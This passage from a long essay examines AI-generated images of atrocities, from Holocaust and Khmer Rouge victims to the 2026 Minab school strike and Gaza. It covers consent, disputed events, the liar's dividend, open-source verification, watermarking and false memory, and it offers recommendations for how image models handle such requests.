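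*Das digitalisierte Holocaust Gedenken ist keine gefaehrliche Erinnerung* (Institut für Theologie und Politik, 2026), which appeared before Ginsburg's essay, criticises the digitisation of survivors' testimony more broadly. Its title, "Digitised Holocaust remembrance is not dangerous memory", uses the theologian Johann Baptist Metz's term for memories of suffering that unsettle people in the present. The criticism seems too harsh on recordings, because what a survivor says in a filmed interview can make later audiences uncomfortable. It fits the avatar better, since the avatar's makers can keep rewriting the script until nothing in it bothers them.

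The SPD could have introduced Wolff to the same audience without an avatar. She published an account of the camps soon after the war, and the Bundestag's minutes contain her speeches. An actor could read from them over a real photograph, with each passage's date on the screen. A model asked to make Wolff speak could find those passages and write the narrator's introduction.

### Who can give consent

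A living survivor can agree to a picture or an avatar, and should know exactly what the agreement covers. It might allow recorded answers but no new sentences, or allow a museum to use the result but not a political party. It should also state what happens after the survivor dies. Survivors who tell their story in public give much narrower permission, so Kraus's memoir didn't entitle strangers to invent a portrait of him as a child.

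A survivor who agrees to appear in a scene of arrival at a camp can't consent for the other people shown in it.

Families often know things that no archive records, as Kraus's glasses and Khva Leang's profession suggest. They also have the most to lose from a false picture. But their consent has limits. Loughrey reportedly said that some Cambodian families had asked for the smiles. If so, those families could perhaps have had such portraits of their own relatives at home, but they had no authority over other people's relatives or over what Vice presented as history. Relatives may also disagree. One close relative's objection should usually be enough to stop a public picture, because the museum can show something else and the relative can't easily escape an image that is already online.

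The dead person's wishes are sometimes known, but seldom in enough detail. Ynet's *When the last survivor is gone, can AI be trusted* begins with a grandchild remembering a grandmother who told her story to anyone who wanted to listen. She would probably have been glad for schools to play her recordings, but her willingness to talk is much weaker evidence that she would have wanted software to fill in the parts she never told.

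For many victims there is nobody to ask, because the perpetrators killed whole families. Confirming this takes some searching. Khva Leang, for example, had no surviving children but had a niece. If a search finds nobody, a memorial or an organisation from the victim's community can look after the picture and refuse bad uses of it, as the Tuol Sleng museum did in 2021. But the museum can't supply the consent that the prisoners never gave, either to the alterations or to the photographs themselves. The unaltered portraits can also cause unease. In 1997 the Museum of Modern Art in New York exhibited 22 of them, which Mydans describes as "perfectly framed and perfectly lit".

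The false story about Khva Leang hurt his niece, so inventing details about the dead can do harm even if the dead themselves can't be hurt. Historians often write about the dead without permission, but they can cite sources for what they write, which nobody can do for an invented face. When no one can consent, a model should show the genuine portrait unaltered or leave the face out.

Providers' rules on real people don't settle this, since they mostly depend on consent that a murdered person can't give.

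### What a model can offer instead

A granddaughter might ask for a portrait of a relative for whom she has a name but no photograph. The model should first help her look for one by trying different spellings of the name and asking whether a school, employer or emigration office might have kept a photograph. If they find nothing, it could write: "I haven't found a photograph of her. I don't want to invent her face, but I can make a page with her name and dates, a plain silhouette and the street where she lived."

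She may still want a face. If an older relative remembers the woman, the model could make a pencil drawing from the relative's description, and the caption could read "as her sister remembered her". The drawing shouldn't look like a photograph, even if she promises to keep it at home, because her grandchildren may find it in an album and not know that a computer made it.

A teacher who needs a child in a ghetto scene can usually use an anonymous figure, so that no family finds a stranger's face above a relative's name. The tone can still be hard to get right. One animation on Instagram shows ghostlike children rising from the cast-iron shoes on the bank of the Danube in Budapest, a memorial to Jews shot there. It moved Weiss, who still wanted to hear from the city's Jewish community before endorsing it.

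A composite combines the documented experiences of several people in one invented character. This suits a comic or a lesson that follows someone through several years, provided the makers state next to the character that she is a composite. They might write, "Anna is not a real person. Her story combines the testimony of four women deported from this town", and name the four women if they or their families agree. They should draw Anna, because a photorealistic portrait may end up in a Facebook post as another Hershel Rubin. They should also check her full name against a database of victims, in case it belonged to one of them.

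A wall of identical grey silhouettes could reduce victims to numbers. The filmmaker Rithy Panh, whose relatives died under the Khmer Rouge, described a similar effect at S-21, saying that once the prisoners had been photographed "they were only numbers". A museum with permission to show real portraits should use them, and keep silhouettes for people who have no portrait or whose families don't want it shown.

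Perpetrators have a weaker claim to control how a museum shows them, but a generated picture of one can be just as false. Putting a named officer at an execution he didn't attend accuses him of a specific crime. If he is alive, it may be defamatory, and if he is guilty of other crimes, it gives his defenders an error to point to. Museums seldom need generated pictures of the best-known perpetrators. Kaing Guek Eav, known as Duch, ran S-21 and was later convicted by a UN-backed court in Cambodia, which filmed his trial. A model should find that footage before drawing him. The case of Nhem En, who took many of the S-21 portraits, is less clear. He was a village boy of 15 when the Khmer Rouge chose him for the job, and a sinister generated face would hide how young he was.

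## Events still disputed or under investigation

Historians know a great deal about how S-21 worked, and a court has convicted Duch, who ran it. But if a shooting happened in a village last week, people elsewhere may not know which army the killers belonged to. An image model asked for the scene would have to show them in some uniform, and viewers could mistake that detail for an established fact.

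### Why recent killings need stricter handling

A fake picture of a long-settled atrocity can be checked against a known record. Researchers could compare the viral picture of a Nazi camp with genuine photographs of the camp. In the first days after a killing, investigators are still putting together such a record from whatever appears online, and a lifelike synthetic scene can end up among the genuine footage.

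Footage of a disputed event may later be used in court. Malachy Browne, who co-founded The New York Times's visual investigations team, told the Reuters Institute that within months of the 2022 killings in Bucha, Ukraine, the team had enough evidence for potential use in a war crimes tribunal. If a synthetic picture were mixed in with the real ones, a defence lawyer could use it to challenge the evidence. The lawyer could also ask whether a witness had seen generated scenes before testifying, since doctored pictures can change what people remember.

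Witnesses may also still live near the people they accuse. *Amnesty’s research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) identifies a resident of the Iranian city of Minab only as "Sohrab", because Amnesty International withheld the real name for security reasons.

Reporters can use wording to show that a question is still open, but a photorealistic image has no equivalent. *The Truth Frontline*, a training manual on reporting war crimes from Media Diversity Institute and The Reckoning Project, tells journalists to separate what they know from what someone alleges and what they can't yet verify. It suggests phrases such as "Witnesses said" and advises journalists to be prepared not to publish.

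### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of US and Israeli attacks on Iran, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School for girls in Minab. Reported death tolls differ. DW found early figures of around 150 in a UN report and at least 165 from Iranian state media. Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, cites 168 from the Iranian authorities. A letter to the Pentagon that Senator Schiff's office (2026) published in July puts the reported toll at 175 or more, including about 120 children.

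At first, outsiders couldn't establish who had fired the missile that hit the Iranian school. Iranian officials accused Israel and the United States, and Israel reportedly denied responsibility. *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel, 2026) reports that by 11 March a preliminary US assessment had found the United States at fault and the military had opened a formal investigation. The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) notes that this finding contradicted President Trump's account. The New York Times (2026) found that satellite images, social media posts and verified videos also pointed clearly to the United States. An image generated on 1 March showing Israeli markings on the missile would have looked plausible at the time, but the evidence available ten days later appears to show that it would have been wrong.

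Why the missile hit a school is less settled. An Al Jazeera investigation concluded that the targeting was likely deliberate, partly because the school had been clearly separate from the neighbouring military site for at least ten years. US officials blamed outdated targeting data. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* describes satellite images that fit this second explanation too. The school and the base shared a compound in 2013, but by 2016 a fence divided them. The fence shows that up-to-date information was available, but not whether the people who chose the target had seen it. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using such old data would itself show a failure to take all feasible precautions.

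The official findings have been slow to appear. Lawmakers told reporters that an investigator submitted a first version of the report in April, but US Central Command held on to it, according to a July story carried by the television station KEYT. In September, PressTV's *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike* (2026) cited officials involved in the investigation as saying the US knew within hours that its military was responsible. PressTV is Iran's state broadcaster, so a model should look for the original report before repeating this claim.

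### The graves and the false funeral

Days after the strike, Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small, freshly dug graves. Some opposition accounts run by Iranians abroad called it AI-generated. Alimardani and Rigot (2026), in *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment, report that later verification confirmed the photograph was authentic. They link to a post by Browne as support but don't describe how the photograph was verified.

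The Associated Press also distributed a picture of the graves from the Iranian government, dated 2 March. According to the caption published with Frankel (2026), *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago*, AP made no changes to the picture, but this doesn't rule out changes made before AP received it. An independent check would look for the same cemetery in satellite images from before and after the burials, and in other photographs taken from different angles.

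Meanwhile, a synthetic picture of the funeral was spreading as real. It showed people leaning over rows of wrapped bodies, and a British member of parliament was among those who shared it. Siwei Lyu, a digital forensics expert at the University at Buffalo, pointed out to Full Fact that several shrouds carried identical portraits and some faces were featureless smears. The account that posted the earliest known copy said it had shared the picture "symbolically", to reflect the scale of the tragedy. Lead Stories' *Image Of Bodies Wrapped In White Fabric Does NOT Show Mass Funeral* (2026) adds that the account disclosed its use of AI only later.

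The picture's maker apparently sympathised with the victims and wasn't inventing the deaths. But the picture gave anyone who wanted to dismiss the graves an example of a fake from the same town in the same week. The fake was also unnecessary, because Iranian news photographers photographed the coffins on 3 March and AP distributed their pictures.

Five days into the war, EBU Spotlight's *AI on the frontlines* reported that people were sharing false material about it as real and wrongly flagging real images as false. Chatbots added to the confusion. DW found that Grok, the AI assistant on X, had wrongly connected footage from Minab to a 2014 attack on a school in Peshawar, Pakistan.

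### Real people and footage called fake

Alimardani and Rigot describe similar accusations from Gaza. Saeed Ismail, a 22-year-old displaced from the north, was raising money online to feed his family when Bluesky users decided that he was an AI creation because the English embroidered on his blanket was garbled. Mass-produced textiles often carry such text because their makers use English as decoration. Garbled lettering was once a fair clue that a picture was generated, but here it misled people, and a man who had survived the war spent hours defending the fact that he existed.

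In another case, from April 2024, unknown people used AI to add a third leg to a photograph of an injured man at Al Shifa Hospital. The altered photograph circulated as proof that pictures of Palestinian victims were AI-generated. Tal Hagin, an open-source investigator, traced it to the original, but the altered version kept circulating. It was supposed to look fake, so a model should refuse to add obvious errors to a genuine photograph of a victim. A filter that checks only for gore or convincing deception could easily allow that request.

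A video from an aid site in Rafah in May 2025 showed people waiting and cheering for food from the US- and Israeli-backed Gaza Humanitarian Foundation. Social media users called it AI-generated, but Hany Farid found no signs of that. Alimardani and Rigot still call the video propaganda, because it suggested that Palestinians welcomed an operation at which people had been killed while coming for food. Someone who asks a model "Is this real?" about such a video needs to know both whether the footage is authentic and what its publisher used it to suggest.

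Fake depictions of an atrocity can also help the government accused of it. In April 2026 Eyal Yakoby, a pro-Israel commentator, posted an AI-generated picture of blood-soaked streets in Tehran as a scene from the massacres of protesters that January. The massacres happened, but fact-checkers showed that the picture was fake. According to Alimardani and Rigot, this gave the Iranian government a reason to treat all evidence of the killings as suspect.

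### Measuring the liar's dividend

The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" in 2018 for what a guilty party gains by calling real evidence fake. The accusation of fakery over the Minab graves is an unusual example because the people behind the accounts that made it hadn't fired the missile. Whoever did fire it would still have gained if people believed the accusation.

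Researchers measure the dividend by showing people genuine evidence against a politician, followed by one of several responses. The effect size is

d = (M_claim − M_comparison) / s

where M_claim is the average rating of politicians who falsely claim the evidence is fake, M_comparison is the average for those who respond in some other way, and s is the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual ratings vary. If d is 0.2, a randomly chosen person who read the false claim would rate the politician higher than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 56 percent of the time. Without any effect it would be 50 percent.

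*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five experiments conducted with 15,287 American adults in 2021 and 2022. Participants read about or watched one of four former politicians making an insensitive or embarrassing remark. In four of the experiments, some participants then read no response from the politician, while others read one of two false rebuttals. The first stressed that nobody can tell what is true any more, and the second blamed political opponents.

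In *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) showed 182 people in Germany, mostly students, genuine videos of two American politicians with slurred speech. Each participant then read either an apology or a claim that the video was a deepfake.

| Evidence | False claim | Compared with | Effect on ratings (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, four experiments pooled | Nobody can tell what is true | Silence | 0.17 |
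| Text, four experiments pooled | Opponents are to blame | Silence | 0.21 |
| Video, 2021 and 2022 | Nobody can tell what is true | Silence | No significant effect either time |
| Video, 2021 | Opponents are to blame | Silence | No significant effect |
| Video, 2022 | Opponents are to blame | Silence | 0.14 |
| Video, 2024 (Grohmann and colleagues) | Nobody can tell what is true | Apology | About 1.1 |

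The text results are fairly solid. In the first experiment, the false claims cut the share of participants who opposed the politician from about 44 percent to between 32 and 34 percent. For video, Schiff and colleagues found no effect in three of four tests, presumably because people trusted what they had seen. The exception came just after the 2022 elections, when party loyalties may have been stronger. The share of people who hadn't heard of deepfakes had also fallen by then, to 8 percent from 22 percent in early 2021.

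The German result compares a deepfake claim with an apology, so it is not the dramatic reversal it looks like. The 1.1 is a conversion from the published partial eta squared of .22. Because no group read no response, the study can't show how much the deepfake claim helped the politicians and how much the apology hurt them by admitting the problem. Participants who read the deepfake claim rated leadership about 1.2 points higher on a seven-point scale, but only about 0.2 of that came from a stronger belief that the video was fake. The apology could well account for much of the rest. Still, participants became more likely to think a genuine video was manipulated, which should worry anyone who relies on video evidence.

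Neither research group found that a false claim lowered trust in the media generally. This is slight evidence against the view that fakes make people doubt everything, but one rebuttal in a survey is a weak test of what months of wartime fakes might do.

### What the experiments leave open

All of these experiments concern politicians' embarrassing moments rather than massacres, and the person who called the evidence fake was always the person it implicated. In the cases from Minab and Gaza, strangers called the evidence fake, often accusing a victim. Being told that your grief is propaganda harms you even if nobody else believes it, and ratings of a politician can't measure that harm.

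Alimardani and Rigot's cases show that people call real atrocity evidence fake and that some victims suffer as a result, but not how many viewers changed their minds. Writers also tend to pick striking examples, so the case of the graves doesn't show that most people doubted the photograph.

The two kinds of evidence seem to conflict most on timing. In a further experiment by Schiff and colleagues, a fact-check could eliminate the politician's gain. Alimardani and Rigot argue that lies need only create "an interval of doubt", because correction comes after the first wave of disbelief. Both can be true, since survey participants get the fact-check immediately and people on social media may never see it. The experiments also reflect the fakes people knew between 2021 and early 2024. Current models make much better ones, so the weak results for video may not hold now.

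A model provider doesn't need a precise effect size to decide how to handle lifelike images of current killings. The possible harm falls on people who never asked for the image, and a map or timeline usually gives the user most of what the image would.

### How investigators establish what happened

Browne describes the work as a series of questions about whether an event happened, what exactly happened, and who carried it out. Investigators first collect videos, photographs, posts and official statements, then try to establish the place and time of each one.

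*Geolocation* means working out where a camera stood. An investigator looks for features that don't move, such as a bend in the road, a water tower or the spacing of windows, and searches for the same arrangement in satellite images. Shadows help with the time. If a post of height h casts a shadow of length L on level ground, the sun's elevation e follows from

tan e = h / L

According to the provincial governor, the strike in Minab happened at 10.45 am. The sun was then roughly 51 degrees above the horizon, so a two-metre post would have cast a shadow of about 1.6 metres. An hour earlier, the shadow would have been about half a metre longer. A video that supposedly shows the moment of the strike but has much longer shadows is probably from another time of day.

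Satellite images show what changed between two dates. Amnesty International's researchers analysed more than 30 of them and concluded that precision-guided munitions had hit the school, according to JURIST's *Rights group demands accountability for US strike on Iran school* (2026). Amnesty's *New investigation demands accountability for deadly US strike on school* also draws on video footage and interviews with three independent sources who had direct information about the situation in Minab.

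Sources can seem more independent than they are. DW reports that *Der Spiegel* and the broadcaster RTL both received AI-manipulated pictures from Iran through reputable photo agencies. *Der Spiegel* got them from three agencies, but all the agencies had taken them from the French agency Abaca Press, which had received them from one Iranian supplier, SalamPix. A model that finds the same picture on four websites should check where each site got it.

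Even careful visual investigations can be wrong. After an explosion at Gaza's Al-Ahli hospital in October 2023, some investigations contradicted one another, and newsrooms had to publish amendments and editors' notes. Columbia Journalism Review's *The Future of Visual Investigations, If We Can’t Trust Our Eyes* (2026) argues that the episode exposed the limits of the method. Since specialists with good footage can disagree about who caused an explosion, a model shouldn't present a disputed cause as fact, for example by drawing a rocket.

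The main international guide to this kind of work is the *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations*, which the UN Human Rights Office and the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, first released in 2020. Its rules on preservation matter because posts disappear and files change. Investigators should save the web address, the page's source code, a full-page capture, and the image or video with its metadata. They should also record who collected the material and when, keep one copy untouched as evidence, and analyze another.

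They should also compute a *hash*, a short string of characters derived from the file. If someone alters even one pixel, the hash will almost certainly change, so a court can check that the file it has is the one the investigator saved. A hash can't show that the picture was genuine when the investigator found it.

If someone uploads footage of a killing and asks for a sharper version, the model should first suggest that they save the original, with its hash and web address. Nobody should use a sharpened face to identify a suspect.

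### Reconstructions with traceable parts

Forensic Architecture, a research group at Goldsmiths, University of London, and SITU Research, a New York practice, were among the independent organisations that pioneered these techniques. Both build digital models of places where violence happened. These models can look much like generated scenes, but their makers can explain where each part came from.

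SITU Research reconstructed the deaths of three protesters in Kyiv on 20 February 2014. It matched videos from several cameras to a three-dimensional scan of the street, which showed where each victim was when shot. It then used the autopsy reports to estimate the direction of fire. Someone who doubts the result can check the video frames or autopsy reports and dispute a specific part, which would not be possible with a generated picture of the same street.

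Forensic Architecture had much less to work with at Saydnaya, a Syrian prison that independent observers could not enter. In 2016 its researchers and Amnesty International interviewed five survivors, whom guards had kept in darkness or blindfolded for much of the time. An architect modelled the rooms on a computer as the survivors described them, and corrected the model as they remembered more. The survivors also listened to echoes and picked those that matched the spaces they remembered, which helped the team estimate the size of rooms the survivors had not seen properly. Since rebels opened the prison in December 2024, people have been able to check such models against the building.

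A generative model can help build a reconstruction by transcribing interviews, sorting footage by location or writing code for a floor plan. It shouldn't fill in a missing wall to make the plan look finished, and the makers need to draw a guessed wall differently from a measured one.

### What a model should offer

Suppose an editor asks for a lifelike picture of the Minab school just after the strike. The model should decline that picture, say briefly that people could mistake it for evidence in an open investigation, and point the editor to the agency photographs of the site. Then it can prepare a chronology with sources:

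| Date in 2026 | Event | Source | How certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February, 9.45 am | US and Israeli strikes on Iran begin | US officials, cited by Amnesty International | Official account |
| 28 February, about 10.45 am | A strike hits the school | Provincial governor, cited by Amnesty International | Other evidence confirms the morning, but the exact time comes from the governor |
| 28 February | A Tomahawk missile hits the naval base next door | Video verified by The New York Times | Confirmed, but the video shows the base and not the school |
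| 2 March | Workers prepare graves | Iranian government picture, distributed by AP | Graves confirmed, according to Alimardani and Rigot |
| By 11 March | A preliminary US assessment finds the US at fault | Unnamed official, cited by Bowman and colleagues | Preliminary |
| July | The Pentagon has still not released the results | Senator Schiff's office and KEYT | Check for newer reports |

The chronology should include the date the model wrote it, because a reader may find it months later. It should give the death toll as a range, with the source of each figure. Giving only 168 because it looks precise would hide a real disagreement.

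A map could show the school, the base and the fence, with the dates of the satellite images. Solid outlines could mark what the images show, and dashed outlines what a single witness reported. If investigators haven't established where a missile came from, the map shouldn't have an arrow. If the model draws the map in code, it can write the source beside each shape.

When editors still want a scene of a recent event, the drawing should include only what independent sources agree on. For Minab, that might be the damaged building with the base behind its fence. A drawing of an officer knowingly choosing a school as the target would illustrate one side of an open dispute, even as a rough sketch.

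The model may be most useful in helping people check pictures. When a user uploads a photograph and asks whether it is AI-generated, the model can look for Content Credentials, search for earlier copies, and list landmarks to compare with a map. It shouldn't give a verdict based on odd hands or misspelt text, which is how people went wrong about Saeed Ismail. If it can't confirm the picture, it should say so and list the checks that would help, rather than make a confident guess as Grok did about Peshawar.

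### Victims of crimes nobody filmed

This approach seems to reward perpetrators who keep cameras away. During the crackdown in Iran in January 2026, guards at checkpoints searched phones and detained people who had protest footage. A woman in Tehran whom Alimardani and Rigot call Shahla saw crews wash blood off the streets near her home, but it was too dangerous to take pictures. If a model also won't make a lifelike scene, the authorities largely get what they wanted, and a war with better footage gets the attention. Amnesty had a similar worry about protesters in Colombia when it published its generated pictures.

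The objection is serious, and maps don't fully answer it. A street plan with a shaded area will move fewer people than a photograph of the dead. But Shahla lacked a record that others had to believe, and a generated photograph wouldn't give her one. Yakoby's picture showed roughly what she had described, and its exposure made her account easier to dismiss.

People in her position have found other ways to document killings. Contacts in Iran sent the human rights group WITNESS photographs of blood on a pavement in Shiraz. The photographs showed only the ground, because raising the phone higher could have given them away. The Human Rights Activists News Agency compiled a 1,350-page record of the crackdown that names the victims. A model can help people read, translate or sort such a record by date and street, and it can place a witness's words beside a photograph of the same pavement. For people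 who still have something to record, it can suggest apps such as Tella and Proofmode, which protect footage and its attached data.

A model can also help survivors who want to draw what they saw, with the same precautions over statements and viewpoints as in the case of the village with three witnesses. Once a trial or independent inquiry has settled the main facts, there is much less reason to hold back, and a museum could ask for the kind of drawing that suits Sharpeville.

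## Labelling the picture and what happens when it circulates

A newspaper that prints a drawing of the village massacre can caption it honestly, but the caption may get lost once people repost the drawing. The newspaper therefore needs marks that stay with the picture as well as a caption for its own readers.

### Four ways to mark a picture

A caption can give a viewer more information than any other mark. It can name the sources, state what is unknown and point to genuine photographs. But it isn't part of the picture, so a screenshot or a repost easily separates the two. Among the fake concentration-camp posts that Possin collected on Facebook, a few had identical captions under different pictures. In 24 percent of the posts, the caption showed signs of copying, such as a stray "See less" at the end.

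Words inside the picture survive screenshots and uploads, but cropping can remove them. Amateur Photographer (2026) reproduces a fake scene from Bergen-Belsen with the word "Grok" in the bottom right corner, where it is easy to crop out. The word also means nothing to viewers who haven't heard of the chatbot. "Drawing made with AI", written across the school wall behind the villagers, would be clearer and much harder to cut out. Someone determined to deceive could still paint over it, but people who repost carelessly won't bother. OpenAI tells users on a help page that they can ask for a visible mark, but a model that draws an atrocity should add one without being asked.

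A program writes Content Credentials by recording which tool made the picture and when, adding a hash of the picture, and signing the record with a secret key. Checking software confirms the signature and compares the hash, so the check fails if someone has changed the picture since. Camera makers and news organisations use the same standard for real photographs, so a viewer has to read the record to see whether the picture was generated.

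This record is detailed but easy to lose. Uploading, resizing or converting a file can remove or break it, according to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). A screenshot is a new file without the record.

OpenAI began adding Google DeepMind's SynthID watermark to its images in May 2026. A screenshot usually copies this hidden signal. The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google’s SynthID* describes the watermark as designed to persist through screenshots, resizing and compression, but OpenAI's help page warns that compression, cropping, noise and edits can degrade it. Neither source reports how often the watermark survives.

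| Mark | What it tells a viewer | After a screenshot | After a crop | After an upload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caption | Whatever the maker writes, including sources | Lost unless it is in the shot | Lost | Lost if the next person writes another |
| Words in the picture | A short statement | Survive | Survive unless they are in the part cut off | Survive |
| Content Credentials | Tool, date, possibly edits | Lost | Often lost or broken | Often lost |
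| SynthID | That a supported tool made or exported the picture | Usually survives | May weaken | Usually survives, but compression may weaken it |

### What a check can establish

OpenAI combines Content Credentials with SynthID because each makes up for a weakness in the other. Its public checking tool looks for both. If a curator finds the village drawing on Facebook and uploads a screenshot of it, the credentials will be gone, but the tool may still detect the SynthID watermark and report that the picture came from OpenAI.

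A negative result means much less. The picture may predate the watermark, have lost its signals through editing, or come from another company's model, which the tool doesn't cover. It may also come from a model that someone ran on their own computer without adding any marks. OpenAI therefore has the tool give no definite conclusion when it finds no signal. A journalist shouldn't treat "no signal found" as evidence that a photograph of a massacre is real.

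A positive result can mislead too. According to the help page, a signal means that OpenAI's tools generated *or exported* the file, and people also use these tools to edit real photographs. If someone asks ChatGPT to brighten a genuine photograph of a mass grave, the result may carry the same watermark as an invented scene. A denier could then post it and invite everyone to check. The credentials might show that the picture began as an upload, but a screenshot would keep only the watermark, which probably couldn't distinguish an edited photograph from an invented one. The best rebuttal is an earlier copy of the photograph with a documented date.

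Even if all the signals are intact, they don't show whether a picture is accurate, who made it or why. A museum's careful drawing and a clickbait picture of the same camp could get identical results from a check of those signals.

### The memorials' open letter

Fake pictures of concentration camps began to appear in the spring of 2025. Iris Groschek, a historian at the Hamburg memorials, told the news agency AFP that they were very common by the end of that year. CBS News, which carried the interview, reports that some sites were posting one per minute.

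Much of this is done for money. Amateur Photographer cites a BBC investigation in which a Pakistani creator said that a page with 300,000 followers could earn $1,000 a month if it had "premium content" for audiences in Britain, the United States and Europe. One page, Whispers of History, advertised "true, human stories from the darkest chapters of the past". Facebook's records show that it started in March 2024 as "Indah Setiani", became "History Teller" in June 2025 and took its present name that December. Anyone can look up these earlier names, which are better evidence about a page than its own description.

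On 13 January 2026, German memorials, archives and museums published an open letter to social media platforms. FAZ's *KI-Fakes zum Holocaust* (2026) reported more than 30 initial signatories. Gedenkstättenforum's *Konsequentes Vorgehen gegen KI-generierte Holocaust-Verfälschungen auf Social Media-Plattformen* (2026), a version of the letter dated 27 March, lists about 70, including the Mauthausen memorial in Austria and Kazerne Dossin in Belgium. The total is approximate because some institutions signed both separately and as part of a group.

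The English text, Stiftung Hamburger Gedenkstätten und Lernorte's *Consistent Action Against AI-generated Holocaust Distortions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), attributes the pictures to two motives. Content farms use the emotional force of the Holocaust to get clicks and advertising money. Others want to dilute the facts, shift the roles of victim and perpetrator, or spread revisionist stories. The memorials also warn that users increasingly question authentic documents, and add that they don't oppose AI in historical education. They ask platforms to:

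1. act against AI content that distorts history before users report it
2. let users report such content as misinformation
3. exclude the accounts behind it from all programmes that pay creators
4. label all AI-generated content, and remove it if it breaks the labelling rule
5. work with memorials, archives and experts on better detection

Cutting off advertising income is probably the best of these demands. It removes the content farms' reason for posting, and if a platform makes a mistake, the account loses income but no picture disappears. Automatic removal is riskier, as YouTube's deletion of Syrian war footage showed. But people who make fakes for political reasons don't need that income, so the platforms would still need the other measures.

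Groschek said that no American social media company had answered the letter by late January. TikTok replied that it wanted to stop paying the accounts in question and introduce "automated verification". Meta told German television that it had deleted some reported accounts for inauthentic behaviour and that spotting AI content was technically difficult. The media researcher Jan-Hinrik Schmidt, quoted in Leibniz-HBI's *AI-Generated Holocaust Distortions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), thinks platforms currently have little interest in regulating any content because Donald Trump and others readily call this an attack on free speech.

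Platforms differ a lot in how much they remove. In CyberWell's collection of antisemitic AI-generated posts, TikTok had removed 88.2 percent of those it hosted, Meta 67 percent, YouTube 28.1 percent and X 20 percent. CyberWell suggests that TikTok and Meta removed more because their rules address AI-generated content more explicitly. It also warns that violent posts often drew hundreds of thousands of views or more before a platform took them down. These figures concern hateful posts, so they are a poor guide to how platforms treat a sentimental fake that breaks no rule on hate speech.

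### A hundred posts from Facebook

The Hamburg memorials wanted more than scattered observations, so Possin collected 100 Facebook posts, 50 with images and 50 with videos, dated from 1 June to 7 August 2026. Possin first searched for "Neuengamme", the camp near Hamburg, then searched for concentration camps in general and added posts that Facebook's algorithm suggested. The posts came from 60 accounts, and all but one seemed to address an English-speaking audience.

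| Sign that AI made the post | Images | Videos | All posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label from Meta | 52% | 16% | 34% |
| AI company's watermark | 2% | 26% | 14% |
| None, even in prominent comments | 34% | 48% | 41% |

Meta labelled few of the videos, and Possin doesn't establish why. On about one post in five, a user pointed out in a prominent comment that AI had been used.

The stories were often uplifting. A third of the posts showed prisoners helping or comforting one another, and 28 percent showed them as grateful to their liberators. Only 18 percent focused on the perpetrators, and 11 percent showed dead or badly injured prisoners. The categories overlap, so these figures can't be added up. Possin concludes that the posts romanticise the Holocaust more than they play it down. Someone who learned about the camps from these posts would think that prisoners typically shared bread and were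 rescued.

The videos looked more like feature films, while the images more often imitated historical photographs. Across the whole sample, 61 posts were in black and white. Prisoners spoke English in 16 percent of the videos but German in only 4 percent. Some videos had a narrator who stopped before the end of the story, perhaps because most clips lasted only 8 to 16 seconds.

None of the posts went viral. The median post had 115 likes and the most popular had 2,307. Possin thinks the danger comes from the number of posts. This fits how content farms work, since an account can post many pictures that get little attention when each one costs almost nothing to make.

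Possin acknowledges that the sample isn't random, covers only Facebook, and favours posts about Neuengamme. Possin limited the number of posts from the busiest accounts, but one of them, Forgotten Chapters, still supplied 12 of the 100. The sample may also miss the most convincing fakes, because a researcher can include only posts recognised as AI-generated.

The sample is also small. Even if the 50 videos had been chosen at random, the true share labelled by Meta could plausibly lie between 8 and 29 percent. The gap between images and videos is too wide to be chance in a random sample of this size, but the way Possin found the posts could have affected it.

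These label rates matter for how a viewer should read a post with no label. If the platform never labels a genuine photograph by mistake, then

odds that an unlabelled post is AI-generated = odds before checking × (1 − share of AI-generated posts with a label)

Suppose a viewer thinks a camp picture is as likely to be fake as real. If 34 percent of fake pictures are labelled, a missing label should lower the chance that this one is fake only from 50 to about 40 percent. At the 16 percent rate for videos, the chance should fall only to about 46 percent. Many users probably read much more into a missing label than that.

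### What labels do to belief

In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) showed people news headlines and attached warnings to some of the false ones. People rated the false headlines without a warning as more accurate than they did when no headline had one. The effect was small, and the experiment used headlines rather than pictures, but it suggests that labelling only some fake pictures may make the rest more believable.

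A label can also reduce belief in things that are true. In *People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated, Even if True or Human-Made* (2024), Altay and Gilardi tested headlines with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. The label "AI-generated" lowered accuracy ratings for both true and false headlines, by about a third as much as the label "false" did. Labelling an accurate drawing of a real massacre only as "made with AI" may therefore make some readers doubt that the massacre happened. A caption should confirm the event as well as disclose the tool, for example, "The killings shown in this AI-generated drawing are documented."

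Disclosing that a picture is AI-generated doesn't cancel its influence either. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings*, showed people a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing. A specific warning that the video was fake reduced its influence but didn't remove it. Many participants who believed the warning still relied on the video when judging the person's guilt. Fake footage of a named soldier at a killing could do similar harm even if it were clearly labelled.

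### False memories

Sacchi, Agnoli and Loftus (2007), in *Changing History*, tested how doctored photographs affected the memories of 299 people in Italy. Some saw the photograph of the man facing the tanks in Beijing with a large crowd added, and they remembered more people taking part in the protest. Others saw a photograph of a peaceful demonstration in Rome with signs of aggression added, and they remembered more violence.

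Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2024) tested the same idea with AI in *Synthetic Human Memories*. Two hundred people looked at a set of images and then did an unrelated task. Next, one group of 50 saw the same images again, a second saw AI-edited versions, a third saw AI-generated videos made from the originals, and a fourth saw AI-generated videos made from the edited versions. Everyone then answered questions about the images they had seen at the start. The group that saw videos of edited images had 2.05 times as many false memories as the group that saw the originals again, and was 1.19 times as confident in them.

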